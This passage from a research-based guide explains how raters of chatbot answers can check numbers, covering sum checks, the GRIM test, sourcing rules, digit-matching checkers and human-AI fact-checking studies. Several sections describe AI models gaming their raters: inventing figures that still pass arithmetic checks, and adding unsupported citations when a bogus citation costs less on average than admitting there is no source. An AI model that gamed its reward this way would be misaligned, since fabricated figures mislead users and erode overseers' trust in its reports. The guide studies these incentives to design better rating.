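Rounding cannot explain the gap, because any cost and percentage that round to the stated figures give a saving between about $55,250 and $55,400. The stated saving of $61,300 is 41.2% of the cost, so a percentage stated four points too low would explain it. The saving might also include something the answer left out. The rater can't tell which figure is wrong, only that the three cannot all be right as presented.

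In this case the error is too small to reverse the advice. After the $38,000 fee, the clinic would gain about $17,300 a year instead of $23,300, and reminders would still look worthwhile. The error still matters because nobody calculated the saving from the stated cost, which gives a rater reason to ask where that cost came from.

Raters should do such sums deliberately, because several readers in Appelman's experiment had trouble recognising mathematical errors in articles they had just read. Other checks take only a few seconds. The shares of a whole should add up to about 100%, and a total should match its parts. Raters should also distinguish percentages from percentage points. If 18.4% of appointments are missed and that rate falls by 37.2%, the new rate is about 11.6%. The rate cannot fall by 37.2 percentage points, because it would drop below zero.

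Invented figures can pass these checks. If the answer had put the saving at $55,300, every sum would have worked, but every figure would still have been invented. A failed check is therefore much stronger evidence than a passed one. Suppose that half of all answers like this one contain invented figures, and that the sums fail in 20% of those answers but in only 2% of the rest. The chance that the answer contains invented figures rises from 50% to 91% when the sums fail, but falls only to 45% when they work.

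Training could weaken the check further. A model that loses reward only when its figures contradict each other can keep inventing numbers without penalty, as long as it multiplies them correctly.

### The GRIM test for averages

A reported average can be impossible even when the answer gives no other figures to compare it with. *The GRIM Test* (2017), by Nick Brown and James Heathers, presents their test for such averages in psychology papers. GRIM stands for "granularity-related inconsistency of means".

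If 15 people each reply with a whole number, such as a rating from 1 to 5, their replies add up to a whole number, so the mean must be a whole number divided by 15. To test a reported mean of 3.48, the rater multiplies it by 15, which gives 52.2, and then divides the whole numbers on either side by 15. Since 52/15 is 3.47 and 53/15 is 3.53, 15 whole-number replies cannot have a mean of 3.48. Either the mean, the number of people or the description of the replies is wrong.

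The test works only under certain conditions:

- **The replies are whole numbers.** Ratings and counts qualify, but weights and times usually don't.
- **The number of replies is known.** If the answer says 15 people where the study had 25, the mean of 3.48 is fine, since 87/25 is exactly 3.48. People who skip a question cause the same problem.
- **The group is small enough for the decimals reported.** With two decimal places, the test can catch nothing once there are 100 replies or more, because every two-decimal mean is then possible.
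- **The mean covers one question, or the rater allows for more.** If each of the 15 people answered four questions and the mean covers all 60 replies, 3.48 is possible again, because 209/60 rounds to it.

The mean of N whole-number replies, rounded to two decimals, can have only N of the 100 possible decimal endings when N is below 100. An invented mean with random decimals therefore has a 1 − N/100 chance of having an ending that can't occur, which is 85% for 15 replies but only 10% for 90.

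The same reasoning applies to percentages, which are averages of zeros and ones. In a group of 250 patients, each one accounts for 0.4 of a percentage point, so a reported 18.5% must be wrong, though 18.4% would be possible. A rater could catch this error without knowing how many patients missed their appointments. For percentages reported to one decimal place, this check can detect some impossible figures in groups of up to 999.

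Brown and Heathers sampled 260 recent articles from leading psychology journals and could test 71 of them. Of those 71, 36 appeared to contain at least one impossible mean, and 16 contained several. The test cannot distinguish misconduct from typing errors or unreported missing replies. The results suggest that expert reviewers rarely do this arithmetic, although it takes less than a minute per mean.

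Raters of chatbot answers will use the test less often, because many answers that give an average leave out how many people it was based on.

### Comparing a figure with something familiar

A rater needs a sense of scale to catch a lone figure that is a thousand times too large, because arithmetic can't check a figure on its own. Many people lack this sense for very large numbers. Nautilus' *How to Understand Extreme Numbers* describes a 2013 study by the psychologist David Landy and colleagues, who asked people to place large numbers on a line. About 35% of participants placed a million, a billion and a trillion at equal distances. Many treated 980 million and 2 billion as nearly identical, though they were good at comparing numbers within the millions. A rater who does the same may not notice when an answer says "billion" instead of "million".

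Converting the figure into a smaller, more familiar one helps with this. Cao, Spatharioti and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing scalable strategies for generating numerical perspectives*, tested a rule that divides any dollar amount by the US population and rounds the result to two significant digits. It turns $330 billion into about $1,000 per person. Participants acting as news editors rated these comparisons about as highly, on average, as ones a more complex system had matched to the article's subject. A combination of methods did better than any single one. The ratings measured how useful the comparisons seemed to an editor, so they don't show how many errors the rule would catch.

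The evidence on catching errors comes from the 2016 experiments in *Improving Comprehension of Numbers in the News*, by Pablo Barrio, Daniel Goldstein and Jake Hofman. The researchers first had online workers write sentences comparing figures from newspaper articles with more familiar quantities. For the claim that Americans own almost 300 million firearms, the top-rated comparison was that this is about one for every person in the country. Such sentences helped readers detect altered figures, remember figures, and estimate ones they had not seen.

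That supports giving comparisons to raters, but the experiments tested only "a handful" of comparisons, as Cao and colleagues point out. The readers were also given their comparisons, whereas a rater would usually have to think of one, and a badly chosen comparison could make a correct figure look absurd.

A team could reduce both problems by giving raters a short list of reference quantities, such as national populations, government budgets and typical salaries. The team should choose quantities more for familiarity than for exactness. According to Microsoft, where Goldstein and Hofman work, Americans find Pakistan's area easier to grasp when it is described as roughly twice California's than as five times Georgia's, although the Georgia comparison is more accurate.

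Whether the clinic's $148,720 looks plausible can depend heavily on the comparison. Dividing it by the 46 patients who failed to attend gives more than $3,200 each, which seems far too much for a routine appointment. But the 46 patients may not represent a full year at a typical clinic. If we assume, for this example only, that a missed appointment costs $200, the yearly cost implies about 740 missed appointments. At a rate of 18.4%, the clinic would then have about 4,000 appointments a year, or 16 per working day, which is unremarkable. This doesn't confirm the figure, but it shows that the rater should ask how many appointments it covers and how much each one costs.

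### Who measured it, and what exactly did they measure?

Another quick check is to imagine how someone would have produced the number. The clinic's staff could have counted 46 patients, but the yearly cost for a "typical" clinic would have required a survey of many clinics. Somebody would have had to compare clinics or periods with and without reminders to find that reminders cut the cost by 37.2%. An answer based on such work can normally include some detail about it, even if only the country and year.

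A rater who cannot think of anyone who could have measured a quantity has good reason to ask for a source. The number may still be sound, because companies and public bodies collect some surprising data that the rater may never have heard of, so this doubt alone is a poor reason to call it false.

The rater should also try to say exactly what the number refers to, including its unit, its period and its denominator (the group it is a share of). The clinic answer does badly on this check, giving a yearly cost but no period for the saving. It also gives the share of *patients* who miss appointments, which can differ greatly from the share of *appointments* missed, since some patients book many. And if the 37.2% came from a study that counted missed appointments, it would apply to costs only if the missed appointments that reminders prevented would have cost about as much, on average, as the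 others.

Published statistics can fail this check too. Holtzman (2023) examined a much-repeated figure of 58.2%, which came from an infographic about a survey on firearm and ammunition sales. The only description printed with it was "For any demographic that you had an increase, please specify the percent increase," which did not say what had increased. Holtzman's best guess was that the question concerned customers rather than guns. A rater who looked up the number would have found it in a real survey, but would not have found support for a claim about gun sales.

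### Genuine numbers attached to the wrong thing

Language models often make the related mistake of attaching a genuine number to the wrong group, year or unit. Smink calls this a scoping error, and includes in the term numbers attached to the wrong condition or source. To measure how common such errors are, Smink examined the written reasoning of models that were given relevant evidence and asked to check numerical claims or answer questions about company finances.

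| Task | Reasoning with a scoping error | Share of those errors that contributed to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Checking claims | 44.7% | 35.3% |
| Answering financial questions | 26.8% | 81.8% |

Multiplying across each row suggests that scoping errors contributed to a wrong answer in roughly 16% of the fact-checking cases and 22% of the financial ones. The errors were more common in fact-checking but more likely to contribute to a wrong answer in finance, perhaps because a financial question usually has one numerical answer, while a true-or-false verdict can still be correct when a statistic is misread.

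These rates come from small open models (7 or 8 billion parameters), and stronger models probably make fewer such errors. The rates also describe the models' reasoning rather than the finished answers that raters see. Still, they show that a model can misuse a document's numbers even when it has the right document.

Such errors are hard to catch because the digits are correct. A rater who searches a source for "37.2%" and finds it may stop there, even if the source is about dental patients in another country. Recomputing won't reveal the error either if the model uses the misplaced number consistently.

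An experiment with AI checkers points to the same weakness. In *NumPert*, Aarnes and Setty (2025) altered the numbers in true claims to make them false, then asked language models to judge the claims against the evidence. GPT-5 wrongly accepted 11% of the altered claims when a random number of the same length replaced the original, but 67% when only the sign of a percentage changed, such as from 4% to −4%. The second rate is rough because only 51 claims had a reversed sign, and a minus sign in the middle of a sentence is an unusual way to express a fall. Still, the large gap fits the idea that a checker can match the digits and overlook what they mean.

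Showing the checker examples of altered claims helped it catch more errors, but also led it to reject more of the original, true claims. With the examples, the version of Gemini 2.5 Flash that reasons before answering caught 45 of the 51 reversed signs, up from 30, while its false alarm rate rose from 28% to 37%. Newer models may do better on both measures, but a team that warns its raters about misplaced numbers should also watch for more false alarms.

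## Requiring a source for every number

A figure that passes the quick checks may still be invented. To verify 37.2%, the rater has to compare it with its source, and in the clinic example, searching for a trial would have taken more than half of the available time. A team can leave that search to the model by accepting a number only when the answer cites its source, so that the rater only has to read it.

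A source supports a number when it states or implies that quantity for the same thing, place and period, in the same unit. Most problems with sourcing rules arise when raters check something easier, such as whether there is a citation or whether the digits appear on the cited page.

### Do people and models want numbers sourced?

People seem to want sources for numbers more than for most other statements. Ando and Harada (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences*, showed 402 people pairs of sentences from Wikipedia and asked which sentence in each pair should get a citation. Across 2,596 usable pairs, people chose sentences containing numbers 61.9% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had no preference.

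Participants had to pick one sentence from every pair, so the result doesn't mean that they wanted a source for 61.9% of numbers. Wikipedia editors had also flagged every sentence in the set for some fault, such as vagueness or bias, and the researchers counted dates as numbers. Participants picked unsourced health claims even more often, between 57% and 76% of the time depending on the kind of sentence they were paired with. A drug dosage is both a number and a health claim, so it is probably among the claims people most want sourced.

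The researchers gave the same pairs to 11 language models, and all of them chose numeric sentences less often than people did. Mistral Small chose them 48.0% of the time, 14 percentage points (22.6%) below the human rate. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 came within 1.5% of the human rate, at 61.6% and 61.0%.

A model can match the human rate without making the same choices as people. Across all kinds of sentence, GPT-5 and Claude agreed with people on about 61% of pairs, and the best model, from DeepSeek, agreed on 62.7%, compared with 50% for random guessing. Ando and Harada trained five models further on people's choices, which raised agreement by roughly a tenth for three of them and slightly lowered it for the other two. A team that wants every important number sourced should therefore say so in its instructions, because a model that decides for itself will often put its citations elsewhere.

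### Four levels of strictness

"Give a source" can mean several things, and the differences matter a great deal to the rater.

| Requirement | What the rater must do | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| A citation somewhere in the answer | Notice that there is one | Any figure that the cited page doesn't contain |
| A citation beside each figure | Open each page and find the figure | Irrelevant pages that nobody opens, and figures lost in long documents |
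| A quoted passage containing the figure | Read the passage and confirm that the page contains it | A genuine figure about something else, if the rater only matches digits; a page that is itself wrong |
| A figure inserted from a data field or database query | Compare the field or query with the sentence | Wrong words around the figure, a badly defined query, errors in the data |

Suppose a web page contained this sentence (invented, like the rest of the clinic example): "Text reminders reduced missed appointments at nine Norwegian dental practices by 37.2%." The clinic answer says that reminders cut the *cost* of missed appointments by 37.2%. If the answer linked to this page in a list at the end, a rater who only wanted to see a citation would be satisfied. If the link were beside the figure, a rater who searched the page for "37.2" would still find it.

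If the answer has to quote the source sentence, the rater can see straight away that the figure is about missed dental appointments in Norway and doesn't match the claim. The rater should still open the page and search for a few words of the quotation, since a model can invent a passage as easily as a number. If the figure comes from a data field instead, a label such as "change in missed appointments, dental, Norway" shows the same mismatch in fewer words. A program also copies the digits, so 37.2% can't turn into 32.7%.

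Quoted passages could greatly reduce the share of errors that raters miss. The hurried rater described earlier, who checked only a tenth of the figures, missed 83% of errors. If quoted passages let that rater check eight figures in ten, the miss rate falls to 34%. But if the rater only matches digits, and so catches 40% of the errors in the figures checked instead of 80%, the miss rate is 66%. These inputs are guesses, but under them much of the benefit depends on reading the passage for meaning.

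However, fewer figures can meet a stricter requirement, and a database covers only what somebody has put into it. An answer that quotes a passage for each of eight figures would also be tiresome to read. A team can avoid this by having the model put the passages in a separate list that only the rater sees.

### Rewarding the look of sourcing

A model can add a citation as easily as it can add a decimal place. If raters credit citations without opening them, training will produce more citations, whether or not they support the claims. People trusted answers more when they included citations, even random ones, which suggests that raters might credit citations without checking them. Votes on real chatbots also suggest this.

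*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected about 12,000 votes from people who asked a question, saw answers from two anonymous chatbots with web search, and chose the better one. The researchers fitted the Bradley–Terry model described earlier, adding differences between the answers, such as length and number of citations, to see which were associated with winning. Answers with more citations tended to win. The coefficient was 0.209, so an answer one unit higher in citations on the study's normalised scale would beat an otherwise evenly matched answer about 55% of the time.

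The researchers then used a language model to compare claims with the pages cited for them in about 800 conversations. Citations that supported their claims had a coefficient of 0.29, and irrelevant ones had 0.27. Each corresponds to a win rate of about 57%. In some irrelevant cases the chatbot had cited a page on a loosely related subject, and in others it had drawn an inference that differed subtly from what the page said. Citations that contradicted their claims had no significant effect, though with only 800 conversations the analysis could easily have missed one.

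These are correlations, and answers with many citations may be better in other ways. The votes also reflect what people liked rather than what they believed. Still, a reward model fitted to these votes would give almost the same score to a citation that supports a figure as to one that doesn't, so training a language model with it would do little to favor citations that support the figures.

Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, found what looks like the opposite. They analysed two sets of comparisons between answers to scientific questions. In the first, 102 researchers judged 12,249 comparisons, and in the second, people who had or were studying for doctorates judged 169. All of them had access to the cited sources. The table shows how much an answer's chance of winning changes when its lead on each measure grows by one standard deviation.

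| Measure | 12,249 comparisons | 169 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| More varied citations | +1.8 points | +11.7 points |
| More citations in total | −3.5 points | −6.5 points |
| More mismatches between the text and the reference list | Not measured | −10.1 points |

One explanation is that people who can look at the sources stop being impressed by how many there are. Researchers also work with references regularly and may notice padding that the general public misses. Both explanations are plausible, but neither study varied access or expertise alone, so they don't show how much each contributes.

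The two studies may also disagree partly because they counted differently. Hou and colleagues measured variety with Shannon entropy, which is high when an answer spreads its citations evenly over many sources. Four citations to four different papers score 2 bits, as do eight citations that use each of those papers twice, but eight citations to a single paper score 0. Because the analysis includes both variety and total number, the penalty for "more citations" is largely a penalty for citing the same sources again. Miroyan and colleagues did not separate the two, so their users may have been responding to the wider range of sources that often comes with a longer list. If so, both groups like variety, and only the researchers' data show irritation with repetition.

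It is better for a rule to require that the rater can trace every number, and to let one clearly placed citation cover several figures from the same source. A rule that says "Put a citation beside each figure" would repeat the same reference four times for four figures from one table, which is the pattern the researchers disliked.

Hou and colleagues also gave the same comparisons to four open AI models, which could see the citations but could not open them. In the larger set, all four favoured varied citations more strongly than people did. In the smaller set, none showed the researchers' clear dislike of mismatched references.

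The team also deliberately damaged the reference lists. Scrambling the words in the titles or replacing the publication years with wrong ones lowered each model's preference for the damaged answer by 6 to 20 percentage points. Shuffling the web addresses, so that each title led to another paper on the list, lowered it by only 2 to 4 points, and the drop was statistically reliable for just two of the models. An AI rater without a browser can evidently react to a reference that looks odd, but it has little chance of noticing a tidy one that leads to the wrong page, as when a false figure has a respectable link beside it.

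Both kinds of rater can fix this by counting a citation as support only after a person or program has looked at what it leads to. They should give an unopened citation the same credit as no citation.

### Searching the cited text for the number

Opening every link takes time, so it's tempting to have a program look for the digits. Jia, Kamboj and colleagues (2026), in *Nomad*, describe such a program, which they built to evaluate their own system for writing research reports. It uses fixed rules and no language model. It extracts every number from a sentence, list item or table row, converts it to a standard form (so that $1.5M becomes 1500000), and searches for the same value in ever wider circles. The score depends on where the value turns up:

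- **In a source cited in the same sentence, item or row:** 1.0.
- **In a source cited elsewhere in the section:** 0.8 if the sentence had no citation of its own, or 0.4 if it had one that lacked the number.
- **In a source cited elsewhere in the report:** 0.7 or 0.2, on the same principle.
- **Only in earlier sections or in the system's own research log:** 0.5.
- **Nowhere:** 0, or 0.1 if the program could not retrieve the cited page.

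The scale scores a citation that points to the wrong place lower than a missing citation. This is sensible to copy because it encourages a model to leave the citation out instead of guessing when the source of a number is unclear.

The program looks for exact values, so it rejects many honest figures. It finds no match if the answer rounds the source's 37.18% to 37.2%, converts pounds to dollars, or calculates 18.4% from a source that reports 46 patients out of 250. The source still supports all three figures, because it implies them. The program never checks a number written in words, such as "about a third", because it extracts only digits. A model trained on this score would learn to copy figures out in full, regardless of what the reader needed.

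The rule also accepts figures that match a source by accident. If a source contains 30 different whole numbers between 10 and 99, an invented two-digit number has a one-in-three chance of appearing in it. If the program searches ten such sources, each with an unrelated set of numbers, the chance of at least one match is about 98%. In a long report with many citations, the clinic's figure of 46 patients would very likely pass, while $148,720 would almost certainly fail.

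An older experiment shows that matching numbers by value often links them to the wrong entry. In *Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references*, Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023) linked each number in summaries of basketball games to any entry in the match statistics with the same value. Three of the researchers then judged whether each link led to the entry the sentence was about. Only 35% to 46% did, depending on which model had written the summary. Basketball statistics are an extreme case, with hundreds of small numbers per game, but the tables in a government report can be just as crowded.

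Even when a number's match with its cited source isn't accidental, the source may be describing something else. Jia and colleagues give the example of a report that says revenue grew by 15% and cites a page where the 15% is growth in the number of *users*. Searching for the digits can't catch this error, so they also have a language model read each claim beside its cited source and decide whether the source supports it fully, partly or not at all.

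They applied both checks to reports by Nomad, OpenAI's o3-deep-research and the open-source GPT Researcher. Each system wrote 35 reports in each of four settings: on global health and development or on AI research, with or without a supplied set of documents. The ranges below cover the four settings.

| System | Share of numbers found in sources | Weighted number score (out of 100) | Score for support in meaning (out of 100) |
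|---|---|---|---|
| Nomad | 76–84% | 60–68 | 46–68 |
| o3-deep-research | 22–33% | 65–78 | 73–82 |
| GPT Researcher | 11–21% | 34–45 | 28–48 |

Nomad looks far more trustworthy than OpenAI's system in the first column, but less trustworthy in the last column in every setting. The last column covers all checkable claims, not just numbers, which may explain some of the difference. Still, a team that chose a system by its share of matched digits would have chosen the one whose sources supported its claims less well.

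The first two columns are hard to reconcile. A number that appears in no source gets at most 0.5, so if only a third of a system's numbers were in its sources, its average could not exceed about 0.67, or 67 out of 100, but OpenAI's system scored 78 in one of the four settings. The two columns must therefore be based on different averages or different definitions of a match. For example, if the score is an average over reports, a few reports with many unmatched numbers would lower the overall share much more than the score.

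These figures don't show how many numbers are false, because an unmatched number may be correct but rounded, or may come from a page that the program failed to load. Nomad's citation system also suits the test, because it stores the text of each source and refers to it by a short key, so the model never has to write out a web address. The results do show that a long list of references doesn't guarantee that the numbers in a research report appear in those sources.

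A digit search is most useful for deciding where a rater should look. When a number doesn't match, the rater should glance at the source to see whether rounding or conversion explains it, and even when one does match, someone still has to read the words around it. The team could also let the program accept any value that rounds to the stated figure. That would allow 37.2% to match, but it would also admit more accidental matches, especially for short numbers.

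### Figures taken straight from data

Recording the source of each number as the model writes avoids having to guess it afterwards. In SymGen, a method from Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, the model receives a set of data and writes references to its fields in place of the values. For example, the model writes a reference to the home team's points in the final quarter, and a program fills in "30". A reader who hovers over the finished number sees which field it came from. In the basketball summaries, more than 99% of these references led to the right field, compared with 35% to 46% when values were matched to fields afterwards.

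The researchers tested whether the hover labels help people check summaries. Sixty participants each read four summaries next to the full statistics, two with the labels and two without, and decided whether each summary was consistent with the data. About half of the summaries contained a planted error, made by swapping one reference for another whose value differed by no more than 2. The average time to a decision fell from 2.50 minutes without the labels to 1.98 minutes with them.

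The labels did not help participants find more errors, but they did save time. Participants could take as long as they liked and earned a bonus for correct answers, so they could check thoroughly with or without the labels. A rater with a strict limit might use the saved half-minute for extra checks and catch more errors, but the study didn't test that. Participants also felt slightly more confident with the labels (4.63 against 4.44 on a five-point scale) though they were no more accurate, which calls for some caution.

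This experiment used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and newer models are probably better at writing the references. Regardless of the model's ability, the method's main limitation is that a program can guarantee that "30" is what the field contains, but the model still writes the rest of the sentence and can call those 30 points a season's best when they weren't. The model can also do arithmetic on the fields, and in one error the researchers show, it added 1 to a value for no reason.

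Many questions need a figure that no single database field contains, such as the number of attacks in a region over a year, so a system has to write a query and report the result. *DataSTORM* (Liu, Jiang et al., 2026) describes a system that does this for a database of 1.6 million incidents of armed conflict and protest, and combines the results with web research in a long report. One of the researchers checked 50 numbers, drawn at random from 18 reports, against the query results cited for them. Of these, 86% matched, 10% didn't and 4% were unclear. Because the sample was small, the true share of matches could reasonably be anywhere from 74% to 93%.

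The queries were correct more often than the numbers. The checker judged that 94% of them retrieved the right data for the question, was unsure about the other 6%, and found none clearly wrong. So the errors mostly arose after the system had the correct result, when a language model wrote it into prose. An automatic step that compares each drafted section with its sources failed to catch them. SymGen's approach, in which a program inserts the value, would prevent plain copying mistakes of this kind, and it could be applied to query results as well as to stored fields.

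A correct query can still answer a slightly different question from the one the reader has in mind. Liu and colleagues found that separate queries within one report often defined the same idea differently. For "political violence", one query counted everything the database labels that way, while another counted battles, explosions and remote attacks. Some queries stopped at an end date that others ran past, and some measured the scale of a conflict by events while others used deaths. The team added a step that looks for these inconsistencies and rewrites the queries. This raised the average consistency score on ten topics from 0.41 to 0.55, still well short of 1, which would mean that every group of related queries agreed.

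A rater who can't read database code could not spot any of this from the query alone, so the answer should include a plain description of what the query counted, over what period, and what it left out. The rater can compare that description with the sentence in a few seconds, and a specialist or a program can separately confirm that the query matches the description.

Giving a system access to a database also doesn't guarantee that it will use it. When Liu and colleagues gave OpenAI's research system the full conflict data as files, only 23% of the claims in its reports came from the data, and the rest came from the web. A team that wants figures from a particular database has to require them.

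### When no source can exist

Some useful numbers have no source to cite. If raters require one anyway, the model will learn either to leave those numbers out or to cite something irrelevant. The rater's response should depend on why the source is missing.

Private data often has a source that isn't public. If the clinic manager uploaded the booking records to the conversation, the rater can count the 46 patients in them. If nobody supplied any records, the answer should not give a count for this clinic, and the rater should give no credit for one. A better answer would tell the manager how to get the number from the booking system.

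An answer can show how it calculated an estimate. For example, it might give the yearly cost of missed appointments as 4,000 appointments × 18.4% missed × $200 each, or about $147,000. The rater can then ask for a source for each input and check the multiplication. The manager can replace the 4,000 and the $200 with the clinic's own figures, which makes the estimate more useful than a sourced average for clinics in general. An input can be an assumption if the answer labels it as one.

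Citing the source of a forecast shows only that the source made it. The citation may therefore support "the health ministry expects a 10% fall in missed appointments" but not "missed appointments will fall by 10%". When nobody has measured a quantity, it's usually best to give no figure, say that no measurement seems to exist, and offer the closest available measurement.

The scoring has to allow for openly labelled estimates. Suppose that the penalty for giving such an estimate without a source is *u*, and that the penalty for a bogus citation is *b* if the rater discovers it, which happens with probability *g*. The average penalty for a bogus citation is then g·b, so the model scores better by giving one whenever g·b is less than *u*. If raters discover one bogus citation in ten, the penalty for it has to be more than ten times the penalty for admitting that there is no source. Setting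 *u* to zero for estimates that show their working removes this incentive, provided that raters don't also reward citations just for being there. Users in Search Arena seem to have rewarded them in this way.

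## Checking numbers with search tools and AI assistants

When an answer gives no usable source for a figure, the rater has to find one or decide without one. An AI assistant with a search engine can do most of the searching. It can also compare the figure with what it finds and propose a verdict, but this is riskier because raters may follow the verdict when it is wrong.

### The steps of an assisted check

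Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, describe an AI rater that Google DeepMind built to check one sentence at a time. Given "Reminders cut this cost by 37.2%" from the invented clinic answer, it would work like this:

1. **Split the sentence into claims.** One claim is that reminders reduce the cost of missed appointments, and another is that the reduction is 37.2%.
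2. **Search.** The AI writes queries for each claim and gets about five short extracts from web pages for each query. It keeps searching until it has enough for a verdict.
3. **Select passages.** It picks the most relevant extracts and quotes them word for word, with links.
4. **Compare.** It explains whether the quotations support each claim. For a number, this means comparing the quantity, the unit and the date, as well as what the source measured and where.
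5. **Give a verdict.** The sentence is accurate only if every claim in it is accurate.

The system runs this process 50 times per sentence, discards badly formatted results and takes the most common verdict. Its confidence is the share of the remaining runs that reached that verdict.

If the search finds the invented Norwegian dental study, the AI will need to make the comparison in step 4 properly to reach the right verdict, because the study's 37.2% isn't about costs.

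### Which steps fail for numbers

*A Benchmark for Open-Domain Numerical Fact-Checking Enhanced by Claim Decomposition* (V, Prabhu and Anand, 2025) tested searching for evidence and judging claims separately. Its dataset, QuanTemp++, contains about 15,000 real claims about numbers and dates. Professional fact-checkers had rated each one true, false or "conflicting", which usually means partly true.

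When the system searched using the claim's own wording, its first ten results contained only 32% of the relevant passages. The share rose to 54% when the queries were based on the fact-checkers' published articles, but someone checking a new claim would not have such an article.

Better searching did little to improve the verdicts. RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019 that the researchers trained for the task, classified about 66.5% of claims correctly with either set of results. Its accuracy was 63.2% with no evidence, and only 69.7% with the fact-checker's own article. Comparing the claim with the evidence was therefore the weakest step. V and colleagues think such models have trouble with ranges and thresholds, and with relating a number to the text around it.

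Splitting claims into parts can also make results worse. In *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026*, Sinha and Shrestha (2026) had a small language model divide each claim into at most two parts, and their system's macro-F1 fell from 59.0 to 55.8 out of 100. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for true, false and conflicting claims. Each F1 score is high only if the system finds most of the claims that deserve that verdict and is usually right when it gives that verdict.

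One likely reason is that each part kept the verdict of the whole claim in training. If a claim had one right figure and one wrong one, the system learned to treat both as false. Splitting did help slightly when V and colleagues used it only to write search queries, raising macro-F1 from 55.3 to 57.3. A rater should therefore split a claim to decide what to look up, then judge each part separately.

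### Results from fact-checking competitions

Sinha and Shrestha built their system for CheckThat!, the fact-checking competition whose organisers wrote about the "Numeric-Truth Effect". In 2025, entrants received numerical claims with search results and had to give verdicts. Struß and colleagues explain that for 2026, entrants also received up to 20 pieces of reasoning per claim, all written by GPT-4o mini (a 2024 model), and had to rank them by how likely they were to lead to the right verdict.

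An AI system's early results can be misleading. In *ClaimIQ at CheckThat! 2025*, Anik, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 model, and reported a macro-F1 of 94.5 on claims they had set aside from the training data, although the separate scores for the three verdicts average only 88. The model scored 42 on the competition's test claims. It had probably learned patterns specific to the first set of claims, so a team should test an AI rater on claims from a new source before relying on it.

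Conflicting claims were difficult in both years. Anik's system scored 32 on them, and Sinha and Shrestha's main system, which used another small 2024 model, scored 13. Many misleading statistics are of this kind, with a correct number and a wrong description. But these are two entries using small models, and larger ones may do much better.

### Newer models and altered numbers

Aarnes and Setty's altered-number experiment gave the models the right evidence, so it tested only the comparison step. Their 2025 paper reports accuracy drops of up to 62%, though its detailed results include a larger drop. After seeing two worked examples, an August 2024 version of GPT-4o correctly accepted 86.5% of unaltered true claims, but correctly rejected only 13.6% of such claims when "#" signs hid the digits.

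The drop on claims with hidden digits is weak evidence of how models handle ordinary wrong figures, because those claims contain no figure that could be wrong. The models often filled in the missing digits from the evidence and then approved the claim. The other severe drops came from minus signs, which models often dismissed as typing errors.

A follow-up paper, *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (Aarnes and Setty, 2026), tested GPT-5.4 Pro. The table compares GPT-5.4 Pro with GPT-5, from August 2025, and with Qwen3-8B, a small open model that the researchers trained on altered claims. The two studies used slightly different sets of claims.

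| Claim | Correct verdicts, GPT-5 | GPT-5.4 Pro | Trained Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, unaltered | 76% | 78% | 93% |
| Wrong value after "about" | 94% | 93% | 96% |
| Wrong value written in words | 86% | 86% | 96% |
| Range that excludes the true value | 92% | 93% | 96% |
| Random digits | 89% | 90% | 100% |
| Minus sign added | 33% | 39% | 98% |
| Digits hidden | 20% | 17% | 100% |

GPT-5.4 Pro did little better than GPT-5. When the value itself was wrong, it missed 7% to 14% of the errors, far fewer than hurried people seem likely to miss, but it also rejected 22% of the unaltered true claims. In the earlier formula, the reward gap between correct and wrong figures is proportional to 1 − f − m, which here is between 0.64 and 0.71. An AI rater this good would give a model a strong incentive to get figures right, provided the search had found the right evidence. OpenAI has since released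 newer models, which may do better.

The small model's scores depended on its training data. When the researchers trained it only on ordinary claims, it rejected just 9% of altered ones, down from 63% before any training. When they trained it only on hidden digits, it caught all of those but only 18% of wrong values written in words. A team that trains its own AI rater should therefore include every kind of numerical error it wants the rater to catch.

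Some models also reject accurate approximations. In the 2025 experiment, Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 83% of true claims as written, 61% after the researchers rounded the number and added "about", and 44% after they replaced it with a range containing the true value. GPT-5 was much steadier, at 76%, 75% and 73%. A team should run this check before using an AI rater to assign rewards, because a rater that rejects approximations may teach the model being trained to avoid rounding.

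A checker can make fewer mistakes by declining to judge some claims. *VeriFin* (2026) describes such a checker for financial claims, which combines language models with rule-based checks. In one test, Qwen2.5-7B, a 2024 model, generated 600 claims about company filings. The checker declined to judge ten of them. Of the rest, it accepted none of the 482 wrong claims, but it rejected 73 of the 108 correct ones. With claims by the much newer GPT-5.5, it again accepted no wrong ones, but there were only three. It rejected 37 of the 597 correct ones, or 6%. A checker that accepts no wrong figures may therefore still reject many correct ones, or may have been tested on very few wrong ones.

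### The Google DeepMind experiments

The most detailed evidence on combining people with an AI rater comes from the Google DeepMind study. The researchers took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers judged each sentence, and their majority verdict counted as the correct answer. The AI rater was Gemini 1.5 Pro, further trained on human-written fact-checks. The human raters came from Prolific, and the researchers had screened them for general competence but not for skill at fact-checking.

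Individual human raters were right 75.1% of the time, and the AI rater 87.7%. A majority vote among several raters raised the human score to 80.6% (84.7% in the paper's appendix), still below the AI's.

The sentences covered facts in general, for example that certain elements act as fertilizers for algae. Jain and colleagues report no separate results for sentences with numbers. If numbers are harder to compare than other facts, both the AI and its human raters could do worse on them.

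### Using AI confidence to divide the work

The AI rater was better than people overall, but worse on the sentences where its confidence was lowest. Jain and colleagues therefore kept the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62%, and otherwise used the human raters' majority verdict.

Suppose 33 of the AI's 50 runs on a sentence are usable. If the AI rates the sentence accurate in 20 of them, the confidence is 61% and the sentence goes to people. If it does so in 21, the confidence is 64% and the AI's verdict is kept.

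| AI confidence | Sentences | AI correct | Raters' majority correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 62% | 1,638 | about 92% | about 82% |
| 62% or below | 280 | 60.5% | 71.3% |

The percentages in the first row follow from the second row and the overall scores. Having people judge the 280 hard sentences, only 15% of the total, added about 30 correct verdicts and raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%. A higher threshold would send people more sentences, but this helps only if they judge the extra ones better than the AI does. The researchers chose the threshold on the same sentences they used to measure its benefit, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

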